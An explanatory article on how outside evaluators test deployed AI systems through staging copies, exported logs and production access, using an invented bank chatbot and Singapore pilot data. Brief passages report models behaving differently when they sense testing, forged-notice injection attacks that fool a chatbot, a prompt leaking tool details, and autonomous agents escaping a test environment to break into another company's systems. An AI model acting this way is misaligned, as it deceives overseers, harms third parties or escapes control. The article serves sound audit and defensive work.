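# Evaluating a Deployed AI System from Outside: Staging Instances, Exported Logs and Production Access

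## What outside evaluators are given to work with

An outside evaluation of an AI system is a test or audit by a person or body that neither built nor runs the system. It gives customers, regulators or the board of the organisation running the system a judgement that does not rest on the organisation's word alone. Many of these evaluations cover systems already in use, such as an airport's virtual concierge or a bank's customer chatbot. Evaluators cannot always test these systems where they run. The organisation may instead offer a separate copy, a file of past answers or a set of records, from which the evaluator has to infer how the public version behaves.

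The *developer* trains the system's AI model. The *deployer* runs the system for its users and decides what access to give the *evaluator*, who is separate from both. One company can be both developer and deployer. A software firm may also build an application on a developer's model and sell it to deployers.

### The model and the system around it

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes text in and produces text in reply. Users of a deployed system almost never interact with the model alone. An invented bank, the running example here, rents a language model from a developer and gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that tell it to discuss only the bank's products and never recommend investments. When a customer asks a question, the software searches the bank's help pages and fee tables and pastes the best passages into the model's input,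 a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot also has tools for looking up a balance and blocking a lost card. Filters check each incoming message and each outgoing answer. The customer sees all this as a chat window in the bank's app.

Suppose the chatbot misstates the charge for withdrawing cash abroad. The fee table may be out of date, or the search may have picked the wrong passage. The model may have misread the right passage, or a filter may have removed the sentence stating the exception. A test of the model alone could catch only the misreading. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) make the general point that a model's benchmark score gives a narrow view of a system whose failures can also come from its data or the connections between its parts.

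The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), required testers in its 2025 pilot to examine the whole application, not just the underlying model. One of them, the Singapore firm AIDX, tested a public health assistant and found that testing an application differs from testing a model in practice because an application has complex interfaces and extra components. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) lists the stability of those interfaces among the factors that determine how easily a tester can run tests at scale.

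### Four arrangements

With *production access*, the evaluator sends inputs to the live system that users reach, with its real data, settings and safeguards. For the bank, this access could be an ordinary customer account in the app or a key to the application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

A *staging instance* is a separate running copy of the system, meant to resemble production but cut off from real users. Software teams commonly keep one to try out changes before release. The evaluator can type anything into it, as often as the deployer allows. How well its answers reflect the deployed system depends on *parity*, meaning how closely the copy matches production in model, settings, data, tools and safeguards. The bank's copy, for example, might run the same model and prompt but use last quarter's fee table. A model may also behave differently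 because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Placeholder data, such as customers named "Test User 4", can make the test easier to detect.

*Exported outputs* are system responses that the deployer hands over as a file. They may come from real use or from test inputs that the deployer ran. The evaluator can grade them but cannot ask the system follow-up questions.

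*Raw logs* are the unedited records that the system writes as it runs: inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors. The most useful part for diagnosis is the *trace*, which holds the intermediate steps behind one response, such as the documents retrieved and the tools called. For the misquoted fee, the trace would show whether the chatbot had retrieved the right page. The AI Verify Foundation found that some applications do not keep detailed enough traces in production.

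Two contractual terms go with all four. A *version pin* is a commitment to identify the tested model and settings and keep them fixed for the whole evaluation. An *access schedule* is the part of the agreement that lists what the evaluator gets, when, how and under what limits. A version pin matters because a finding about one version can be wrong about the next. When the consultancy Knovel Engineering retested a property company's management chatbot after a round of fixes, the access-control fault was gone, but the chatbot, which had previously explained its reasoning, now refused to.

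### Where the evaluator stands and how far in the evaluator sees

The four arrangements combine two separate matters, the environment the evaluator can reach (production, a copy, or no running system) and the depth of access. *Black-box* access means seeing only inputs and outputs, *grey-box* access means seeing some internals, and *white-box* access means seeing all of them, including the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. A deployer can be generous about environment and strict about depth, or the reverse, as the bank's options illustrate.

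| Environment | Black-box | Grey-box |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A customer account in the bank's app | The same account, plus the traces of the evaluator's own conversations |
| Staging instance | A chat window on the copy | The copy, plus its system prompt and the passages it retrieves |
| No running system | A file of past questions and answers | Raw logs with traces, and the settings in force at the time |

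The table has no white-box column because this bank rents its model and the developer keeps the weights. A bank that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could give evaluators white-box access.

A request for "access to production" therefore leaves open how much the evaluator will be able to explain. An evaluator with a customer account on the live chatbot sees the answers customers get, but may have no idea why some are wrong. Full traces from a staging instance let an evaluator explain every answer, though those answers may differ from what customers would get.

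Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by depth of access. Internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have either. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users work only from inputs and outputs. This is a rough outline, not based on a survey, and actual engagements vary. For example, AIDX was an invited third party when it tested a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and teenagers, but AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* describes every test as black-box. AIDX could not see the chatbot's internal logic, but it knew the four stages through which the chatbot steers a conversation, and the deployer supplied reference answers for checking facts. Such documents improve a black-box test considerably without exposing the system's internals.

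### What deployers gave in Singapore

There are few public figures on how often deployers grant each arrangement. Some of the most useful come from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or on its way to launch, and an outside party had to test it. Sixteen of the 17 were live, nine in full production and seven in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served the organisations' own staff, and only five served the public, as the bank's chatbot does.

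Ten testers used their own proprietary platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network in the short time available. Testers could still use their platforms if the application accepted outside requests through an API, or if the deployer could share input, output and trace data with suitable safeguards such as anonymisation. The other testers used a mix of custom scripts and their existing libraries. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment.

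Those numbers do not show which arrangements were more common. The figure of ten counts where the testing software ran, and software on a tester's own platform can send requests to the production system as easily as to a copy. The figure of two is a minimum. The foundation was clearer about live data, saying that using it as test material was "not an option during the pilot", even though nearly all the applications were live.

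The foundation also counted obstacles, by number of applications affected:

| Obstacle | Applications (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| API access, throughput, latency or performance | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security constraints | 5 |
| Lack of detailed traces inside the application | 4 |
| Access to subject-matter experts | 4 |
| Repeatability of results | 3 |

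Test data is the most common problem, and part of that problem is access. One hospital had historical records, but staff had to annotate them afresh before automated tests could use them. Sina Wulfmeyer of Unique, whose investment research assistant was among the 17, remarked that test data is very hard to get in a highly regulated industry like financial services, so it would probably be hard to get for the invented bank too. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* records that confidentiality constraints also affected access to system prompts and even to the application itself. The count of four for missing traces probably understates the gap, since a tester who planned to grade only final answers would have had no reason to complain.

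Many engagements took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Much of that time went into choosing what to test. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, while two ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

The sample included only organisations that had agreed to outside testing, so it left out any deployer that refuses all access. About half of the participants were based in Singapore. The pilot also cannot be used to compare what testers found under each arrangement, because the foundation and IMDA deliberately did not ask for the results.

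### The successor sandbox and the case studies of 2026

The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), engagements last up to three months and end in a published case study or report. The organisers introduce deployers to testers, and under AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the two sides choose partners through commercial discussions. The programme supplies no test environment. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a guide for applicants, states that testing is expected to happen in the deployer's environment or the tester's, and that results are confidential to the two.

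AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. Thirteen of them appear as new entries in the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026), and five of those entries give some idea of whether access has changed.

Only one of the five explicitly describes a staging instance. Knovel Engineering tested the accounting agents of a company called Earlybird with about 100 anonymised documents, in what AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* describes as a secure staging environment. It is less clear where the property company's chatbot was tested. Knovel connected the system's endpoints to its own platform, and AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* describes the tests as taking place in a "secure production environment" but also "ahead of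 go-live". Both can be true if the chatbot was already on production servers but not yet open to its users, though a reader cannot be sure.

The other three do not state the environment. They are the children's chatbot, a bank technology company's staff assistant in AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, and a simulated patient for medical students in AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*. The testers of the last two wrote their own test material and needed no data from the deployer. This is one way around the obstacle that 13 applications met in 2025, though it works better for attacks than for checking accuracy. The environment may have been omitted because the sandbox's list of details to publish, which includes architecture, foundation model, metrics, difficulties and effort, has no entry for where the tests ran.

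Testing effort looks larger than in the pilot, where 50 to 100 hours was common. Knovel spent about 240 hours on the property chatbot, and the deployer spent about 50. The Earlybird engagement took 25 days from the tester and 3 from the deployer. Testers spent 30 days on the simulated patient and about 20 on the children's chatbot. At eight hours a day, the testers' time in all four engagements exceeds the pilot's range. The comparison is loose because the sandbox allows more time and two of these engagements included a second round after fixes. The five engagements show no move towards opening production to testers.

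On 18 May 2026 Singapore's government announced a programme to accredit competent testing firms. The programme's stated aims do not include a standard for what deployers should let those firms see.

### Why deployers hold back production access

Privacy is the most obvious reason to restrict access to production logs. A bank's live logs hold names, account numbers and messages from customers distressed about missed mortgage payments. An evaluator with a test account would see none of this, but one with production logs would see all of it unless the bank removed it first, which takes work and can also remove details the evaluation needs.

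Security gives a deployer reason to limit how much evaluators can see, as well as who gets access. In the *Jingjai* tests, a prompt in romanised Thai led the assistant to begin describing how it retrieves information and which tools it uses. The testing firm, Vulcan, treated this as a leak because such details help an attacker probe for weaknesses. System prompts and traces contain the same kind of detail, so giving them to an outsider creates another place from which it could leak.

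On the live service, thousands of hostile test messages compete with real customers for capacity, and five applications in the pilot had trouble with API access or performance even at modest volumes. Some tests also trigger real actions, such as blocking a card when an evaluator asks the bank's chatbot to do so. The risk is greater in systems with memory. Earlybird's software stores confirmed matches between payments and ledger entries and reuses them, so a successful attack with a forged invoice on the live system could keep distorting a real company's books after the test had ended.

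Trade secrets are the remaining reason to restrict access. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that AI companies have become more restrictive about data, model architectures and other components to keep a competitive advantage. Some of the pilot's testers also worried about publishing too much of their own attack methods. A staging instance with invented customers removes most of the privacy problem and nearly all of the danger to the live service. It does little to protect trade secrets, because a faithful copy has the same prompt and retrieval design, and a deployer worried about those will also restrict what the evaluator can see inside the copy.

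## Deciding what access an evaluation needs

Every form of access costs the deployer something in privacy, security or secrecy, so an evaluator who asks for one should be able to name the question it would answer. Three steps lead from the question to the request:

1. Write down the claim under test.
2. Ask what observation would show the claim to be false.
3. Pick the least intrusive access that could yield that observation.

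The claim "the chatbot is accurate" can't be tested because it doesn't specify how many wrong answers would refute it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as judging whether evidence supports a claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. A usable claim therefore names the system, the failure and the threshold. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) advises organisations to set the threshold before testing, so that nobody changes it after seeing the results. For some failures, such as harmful answers about self-harm, it recommends a threshold of zero on known test cases, so a single failure refutes the claim.

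The second step is to rule out tests that could not show the claim to be false. For example, if the claim is about what a chatbot told customers in March and the evaluator can only chat with a copy of it in June, no answer from the copy could disprove the claim, so even a hundred good answers would not support it.

EU law offers a precedent for the third step. Article 74(13) of the AI Act, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets a market surveillance authority see the source code of a high-risk AI system only under two conditions. The code must be necessary for assessing whether the system conforms to the Act, and the authority must have exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. A chatbot that quotes fees is probably not a high-risk system, but any evaluator could sensibly follow the same order of requests.

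Limited access is sometimes enough. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to detect childcare allowance fraud. The Institute could not query the model and had only counts of its correct and incorrect past decisions for each gender. The Institute's analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings, according to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025).

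### The bank's claim

The invented bank's chatbot handles one million conversations a month. Evaluators are testing for answers that misstate a fee or a rule, such as saying that cash withdrawals abroad cost 1% when the fee table lists 3%. The bank claims that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains such an answer.

Even if that is true, there could be almost 1,000 bad conversations a month. The evaluator and the bank should also agree, before counting, whether the failure rate covers all conversations or only those where the failure could happen. If only one conversation in ten touches on a fee or a rule, a rate of one in 1,000 overall is a rate of one in 100 among those conversations.

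Because the bank rents its model, an evaluator who needs the model's internals has to ask the developer as well as the bank. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses a company in the bank's position as its standard example of a grey-box investigator.

### Six kinds of claim

The bank's claim is about frequency, but its board or regulator might have other questions about the same failure. The table below covers six kinds of claim and the three places an evaluator might look. It assumes the evaluator can see traces in the staging instance and the logs, and that production access means ordinary customer accounts.

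| Claim | Staging instance | Logs and exported outputs | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the failure occurs in real use | No. The rate would describe the evaluator's questions, not the customers'. | Yes, if the sample represents all conversations. | Partly. The system is the real one, but the questions are still the evaluator's. |
| Whether an attacker can cause it | Yes for finding attacks, since repeated attempts harm nobody. A clean result carries over only if the safeguards match. | Partly. Logs contain only the attacks that people have already tried. | Yes for confirming an attack. Large numbers of attempts could disrupt the service. |
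| Whether groups of users are treated differently | Partly. The evaluator can change one detail about an invented customer and compare the answers. | Yes, if the file records the group and holds enough cases. | Partly. Test accounts allow the same comparison, but only a few of them. |
| Whether a safeguard is switched on | No. The copy has its own settings. | Partly. An entry from the filter shows that it ran on that message. | Yes, at that moment, with a harmless input that the filter should always block. |
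| Why a failure happens | Yes, if the failure recurs there. The evaluator can change one part at a time. | Partly. The trace shows where a real answer went wrong, but the evaluator cannot rerun it. | No. A customer account shows the wrong answer without its cause. |
| Whether behaviour has changed over time | No, unless the deployer has kept the old version. | Yes, if the logs go back far enough and record versions. | Partly. Repeated tests show change from now on, but not earlier change. |

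A failure rate depends on the mix of questions asked. Customers ask about fees in half-sentences, in the middle of other business, and about accounts the bank stopped selling years ago. An evaluator's tidier questions could produce a higher or lower rate, and the results would not show which. Vadlamani and colleagues make the related point that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled testing. A sample of real conversations tests the bank's claim directly. To grade it, an evaluator needs only the conversation, the customer's account type and the fee table in force that day, with no knowledge of the model's internals.

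**Attacks.** Suppose a customer pastes in a forged notice that the bank has waived a fee, and the chatbot confirms the waiver. One success refutes a claim that attackers cannot do this, however rarely anyone tries it. A staging instance is the natural place to search for such attacks, because the evaluator can try thousands of variations there without touching a real account. Failing to find an attack is weaker evidence than finding one, since somebody else may think of a better one.

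IMDA distinguishes two tests for bias. Perturbation testing changes one attribute of a case, such as the customer's name, and compares the results. An evaluator can do this on a copy of the system. Parity testing compares outcomes across groups of people, which for the bank requires a large number of logs.

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits with records of about 25,800 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. They trained a model to predict who would reoffend and measured how much more often it flagged one racial group than another. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, to the disadvantage of Black people, an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model slightly disadvantaged White people in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500.

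Seeing inside a model may help an auditor less than querying it more, because the outputs can already contain the needed information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and used varying resources to estimate each one's gap between two groups. Access to the classifiers' internal layers reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. With a reasonably large auditing model, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10.

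The bank's evaluator would need far more than 1,000 records, because the failure is rare. If the chatbot misstated fees in 0.05% of conversations with one group and 0.15% with another, 20,000 conversations with the first group would contain only about ten failures. The bank may also not record which group a customer belongs to.

**Safeguards.** To check whether a filter is on, the evaluator sends the live system a message that the filter should block but that would do no harm if it got through. A refusal alone doesn't show that the filter is on, because the model itself may have refused. The filter's log entry for that message would settle the question. This check therefore needs very little production access, plus grey-box access to that log entry.

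A trace of a real failure shows which step to suspect as its cause. IMDA recommends testing each component alone, or removing one at a time to see how the application's performance changes, though components should not be removed from a bank's live system. Component tests can also find faults behind correct answers, such as the retrieval of irrelevant documents. If the model received the right passage but gave the wrong fee, the cause lies in how the model used its input, and the bank's records cannot narrow it down further.

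Even after a serious incident, investigators can be unable to test what caused it. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, it covered seven questions agreed beforehand, and the researchers could not query the main model involved.

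*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and users' behaviour change. It recommends that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions fail. To detect change, an evaluator needs the same measurement at two dates, and usually only logs reach back to a date before the evaluation began. A version pin makes other findings easier to interpret, but it suspends the changes the evaluator is trying to detect.

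### How many cases to test

The chosen access has to supply enough cases as well as the right kind. Suppose a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that one random case is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator therefore sees at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the desired confidence *C* and solving for *n* gives

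*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole case. For a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005, so *n* is 299. At 95% confidence, 3 divided by *p* is a good approximation.

| Failure rate | Bad conversations in a month of one million | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99% | Cases for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 | 917 |
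| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

The last cell contradicts a published figure. In a guest column in AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrote that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. The correct number is about 92,100. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, so more than a third of such tests would miss it. Mohiuddin's figure is 1 divided by 0.0001, the number of prompts that contains one failure on average. IMDA repeated the error in a footnote to its Starter Kit in January 2026. The correct number strengthens Mohiuddin's conclusion that blind brute-force testing is impractical.

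IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the same formula, 50 prompts have a 95% chance of revealing a failure that occurs 5.8% of the time, and 200 prompts have the same chance of revealing one that occurs 1.5% of the time. These samples are reasonable for checking that an application can handle a topic, but they are too small to test the bank's claim. The few hundred cases typical of the Singapore pilot are enough to catch failures that occur around 1% of the time.

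For the bank, 2,995 randomly chosen conversations with no misstated fees would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations contains one. An evaluator who expects that one failure might turn up needs a sample of about 4,740 to support the same claim. At two minutes each, grading 2,995 conversations takes about 100 hours, the upper end of what many of the pilot's engagements took in total.

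These numbers hold only if the cases are drawn at random from the conversations the claim is about, the cases are independent, and the grader recognises every failure. If 300 questions all depend on the same line of the fee table, they are closer to one test than to 300. A grader who spots only 80% of wrong answers needs 373 cases instead of 299 to catch a 1% failure rate. The formula does not apply to attacks, because attackers search for an input that works instead of drawing inputs at random.

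### The argument over black-box access

So far the choice of access has depended mostly on where the evaluator can look, but much of the debate about AI audits has been about how deeply they can look. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for deeper access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading proprietary models had done little more than send queries and read the outputs.

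Auditors who can only query a system cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and they miss unusual failures. Their queries can prove that a failure exists but, however many they run, cannot prove that there are none. They also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model to explain itself does not help, since language models' stated reasons tend not to match how they reached their answers. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

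With white-box access, auditors can also use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would shift the output, to search for attacks efficiently. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from using this method on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Auditors can also examine what a model represents internally, for example to test whether it flatters users by echoing their politics. Examples of even-handed answers are weak evidence that it does not. The evidence would be much stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have documentation, data and internal test results, and proposed on-site rooms, controlled interfaces and confidentiality terms to prevent leaks.

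Later that year Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that any audit of a trained model should have at least black-box access. They wrote that the results of such access are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is true only when the auditor queries the system in use. If the bank's copy has last quarter's fee table, its answers about fees may not match those of the deployed system.

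Cen returned to the question in 2026 as a co-author of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, whose results support part of the case for deeper access. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no outputs, detection scored about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Detection improved as the auditor saw more of the model's internals. The models were small classifiers with five input features, far simpler than a chatbot.

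The other experiment trained small networks to tell the lies of four large language models from their honest replies. With access to the hidden layer nearest the output, detectors trained on 100 transcripts scored 0.92. Without access to hidden layers, detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing on average. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other types. For one of those types, more access made detection worse. The probable reason is that the detectors had learned to rely on details of the training situation, in which a system prompt told the model to lie.

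Even a detector with a full view of the internals can fail when conditions change, and an evaluator testing an unrepresentative copy has the same problem. The evaluator could not tell from the model's weights that the production fee table is out of date, or that production runs without a filter that the copy has. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for wrongly treating a part tested in isolation as if it were the whole. They favour deep access, in proportion to an audit's scope and the confidence it aims for, but consider isolated tests of models and systems insufficient on their own. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had already observed, in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), that evaluators frequently need the associated software to run a model in its functional environment.

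For some claims, though, the live product is the wrong thing to test. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider what a model could do in the worst case, such as helping with a cyberattack, and point out that the guardrails on a released product can hide the model's true abilities. For the bank's claim about fees, the evaluator wants the guardrails in place because they are part of what customers get. Charnock and colleagues also object that limits on the number of requests to a released product may prevent statistically significant results. The bank's evaluator would run into the same limits when sending thousands of questions through a customer account.

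## Testing on a staging instance

The bank's evaluator can test a staging instance without the request limits and real consequences of testing the live chatbot. But each result holds for the live chatbot only if the staging instance matches it in whatever affects that result.

### Setting up the copy

Deployers build copies for their own tests too. GitLab, whose software hosts other companies' code, used to evaluate its AI features on its live service, and explained in a planning note why it wanted to stop. Caps on requests slowed the evaluations, heavy testing risked an outage, and test traffic distorted the figures on how many customers used the features. Its plan had three parts: test accounts with higher limits, working connections to outside model providers, and test data. An outside evaluation needs a little more. For the bank, the steps could be these:

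1. The bank creates logins for test customers and an API key that works only on the copy. It needs at least one login for each account type, since fees differ between them.
2. Someone connects the evaluator's software to the chatbot. At Changi Airport in Singapore, the chatbot's developer set aside about a week to build, test and document this link, according to the AI Verify Foundation.
3. The bank raises the copy's rate limit, the cap on requests in a given period. GitLab planned on 5,000 requests every eight hours. At that pace, a set of 2,995 questions takes just under five hours.
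4. The bank fills the copy with invented customers who have balances, cards and past payments. Awkward cases need deliberate entries, such as a joint account, a card that is already blocked, or an account type that the bank no longer sells.
5. The bank replaces connected systems with stand-ins. The stand-in for the card system accepts a request to block a card, records it, and returns the reply that the real system would give.
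6. The copy logs every request with its time, settings and trace. The evaluator keeps a separate record of what went in and came out, to compare with the bank's log.
7. After each run, a script restores the starting state. Otherwise a card that the chatbot blocked in the first run would change the right answer in the second.

Stand-ins can be simple scripts or recordings. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that runs an AI agent once against its real tools, saves every reply, and replays the saved reply whenever the agent makes the same call again. If the agent takes a different path, its later calls go to the real tools. A bank would have to send those calls to a scripted stand-in.

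The bank will probably operate the copy, since handing it over would mean giving the evaluator the system prompt and filters too. The evaluator then depends on the bank's staff for access and repairs. The bank can also read the test questions in its logs, so the evaluator should hold some back until the last day in case the bank corrects only the answers to questions it has already seen.

### What a copy makes possible

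On a staging copy, the evaluator can let attacks and destructive actions run to completion. Suppose a test customer with two cards reports one stolen, then changes their mind about which. The evaluator can check the records of the stand-in for the card-blocking system to see which card the chatbot tried to block, even if it told the customer something different. The evaluator can also test whether a forged notice gets the chatbot to take an action as well as give a wrong answer.

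It is also easy to repeat runs on a staging instance. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. IMDA advises running at least a subset of the questions several times. If the chatbot misstates a particular fee one time in five, a single run misses the fault 80% of the time, five runs miss it 33% of the time and ten runs 11%.

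The evaluator can switch filters on and off separately. Suppose 1,000 forged fee notices give these invented results:

| Input filter | Output filter | Notices that fool the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 60 |
| On | Off | 20 |
| Off | On | 15 |
| On | On | 12 |

Of the 60 successful attacks, the input filter alone lets through a third and the output filter alone lets through a quarter. If the two filters missed attacks independently, about 60 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 5 would get past both. Because 12 actually do, the filters probably miss some of the same kinds of attack, and adding a third filter of the same kind might not help much.

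Fault injection means making a connected system fail on purpose. In the protocol of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), most injected faults come with an error: time-outs account for 30%, server errors for 25%, rate-limit refusals for 20% and lost connections for 15%. Truncated, malformed and empty replies make up the rest. Plausible but wrong replies may matter more for a bank. Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck tests covered 12 kinds of fault, including a value that was a week out of date. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong reply without crashing, so nothing alerted anyone. The bank's evaluator should therefore have the balance tool return last week's figure without an error.

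A trial shows how an agent handles an injected fault only if the fault takes effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) used two kinds of fault that were triggered when the agent called a particular tool. They took effect in 71% and 74% of trials, and the researchers excluded the other trials. If they had included them, an agent that recovered from the first kind of fault half the time and succeeded in every trial without a fault would have appeared to recover about 65% of the time.

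Two runs can also have the same fault and the same wrong answer even though a later tool call returned the correct value in only one of them, a problem that *SSCBench* (2026) examines. A chatbot that repeats a stale balance after receiving the right one has a different defect from one that never received it, and only the trace shows which defect occurred.

### Where the copy departs from the live service

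Deployers seldom publish comparisons of their staging copies with their live services. The closest evidence comes from researchers who sent the same prompts to a chatbot's consumer interface and to the developer's API. This is relevant to staging because evaluators often reach a staging copy through an API too.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, submitting each question to the API and the consumer interface within seconds of each other. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but the gap varied widely. One Claude model scored 28.4 points higher through the API on a sycophancy test, while the largest lead for the consumer interface was about 3 points. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 scored higher than GPT 5.3 through the API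 but lower in the interface, so a deployer choosing between them on API results would have picked the worse one for its users.

The direction of the difference is also hard to predict. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found that consumer interfaces generally flattered users more than APIs did. But on one measure DeepSeek was more flattering through the API, where it told each side of the same quarrel that it was right in 82.3% of cases, compared with 43% in the interface. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a troubled or conspiracy-minded user. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through an API endpoint that OpenAI documents as a way to evaluate the interface's behaviour. An evaluator therefore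 cannot correct a copy's score by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

A staging instance may run a different model from production. In Wang and colleagues' API tests, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by 4.5 points on average. Two instances may also run different models under the same name. Kirgis and colleagues tested one endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. The usual remedy is a contract that fixes the model version.

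A single line of the system prompt can affect a system's performance. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company told its coding tool to keep answers short in April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Copying the prompt does not guarantee a match between systems. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the system prompts to their API requests, the average size of the gap for the five systems involved fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, whereas a bank can copy its own prompt exactly.

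Wang and colleagues divided the path from question to answer into nine layers, two of which they could not observe: the servers that run the model and the exact model weights. A bank that rents its model cannot observe them either, so even with the most careful staging copy, it has to rely on what the developer says about both.

A staging instance usually gets its retrieval data as a snapshot, which starts to go out of date immediately. A stand-in for a live tool replies instantly with tidy data, so a test against it overstates how well the chatbot handles a card system that is slow or returns messy data.

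Test accounts have little history, so they can miss faults that appear only in accounts with more. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its coding tool to discard old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the tool keep discarding reasoning on every later turn, and users complained that Claude had become forgetful. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce this at first, partly because an unrelated experiment and a display change masked it. A test script that sends one question after another never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it would have missed the bug. States United's *AI and Elections* varied account history by testing Google's AI in a private browsing session and again through an account that had browsed election-sceptic material. The bank's evaluator could do the same with new customers and customers who have complained before.

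Regional settings determine the language, the fees and the rules. The software company Fourtitude.ai designed its customer-service chatbot for use in different South-East Asian countries, and the AI Verify Foundation notes that which answers are acceptable depends on local norms and legal precedents. A good test result in one country is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform in another.

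### Missing safeguards and a dispute over election answers

A staging copy without the production filters can make the live chatbot look worse than it is, because testers see answers that the filters would keep from customers. It can also make the chatbot look better than it is, because testers miss the filters' own mistakes, such as deleting the sentence that states an exception to a fee.

Developers sometimes dispute test results on the grounds that the tested setup differed from the deployed product. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of all answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of Claude's. Anthropic's spokesperson said that some of Claude's key safeguards may not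 have been active because the testers had done part of the work through the API. The nonprofit replied that a separate internal study had found Claude's API and web answers comparable.

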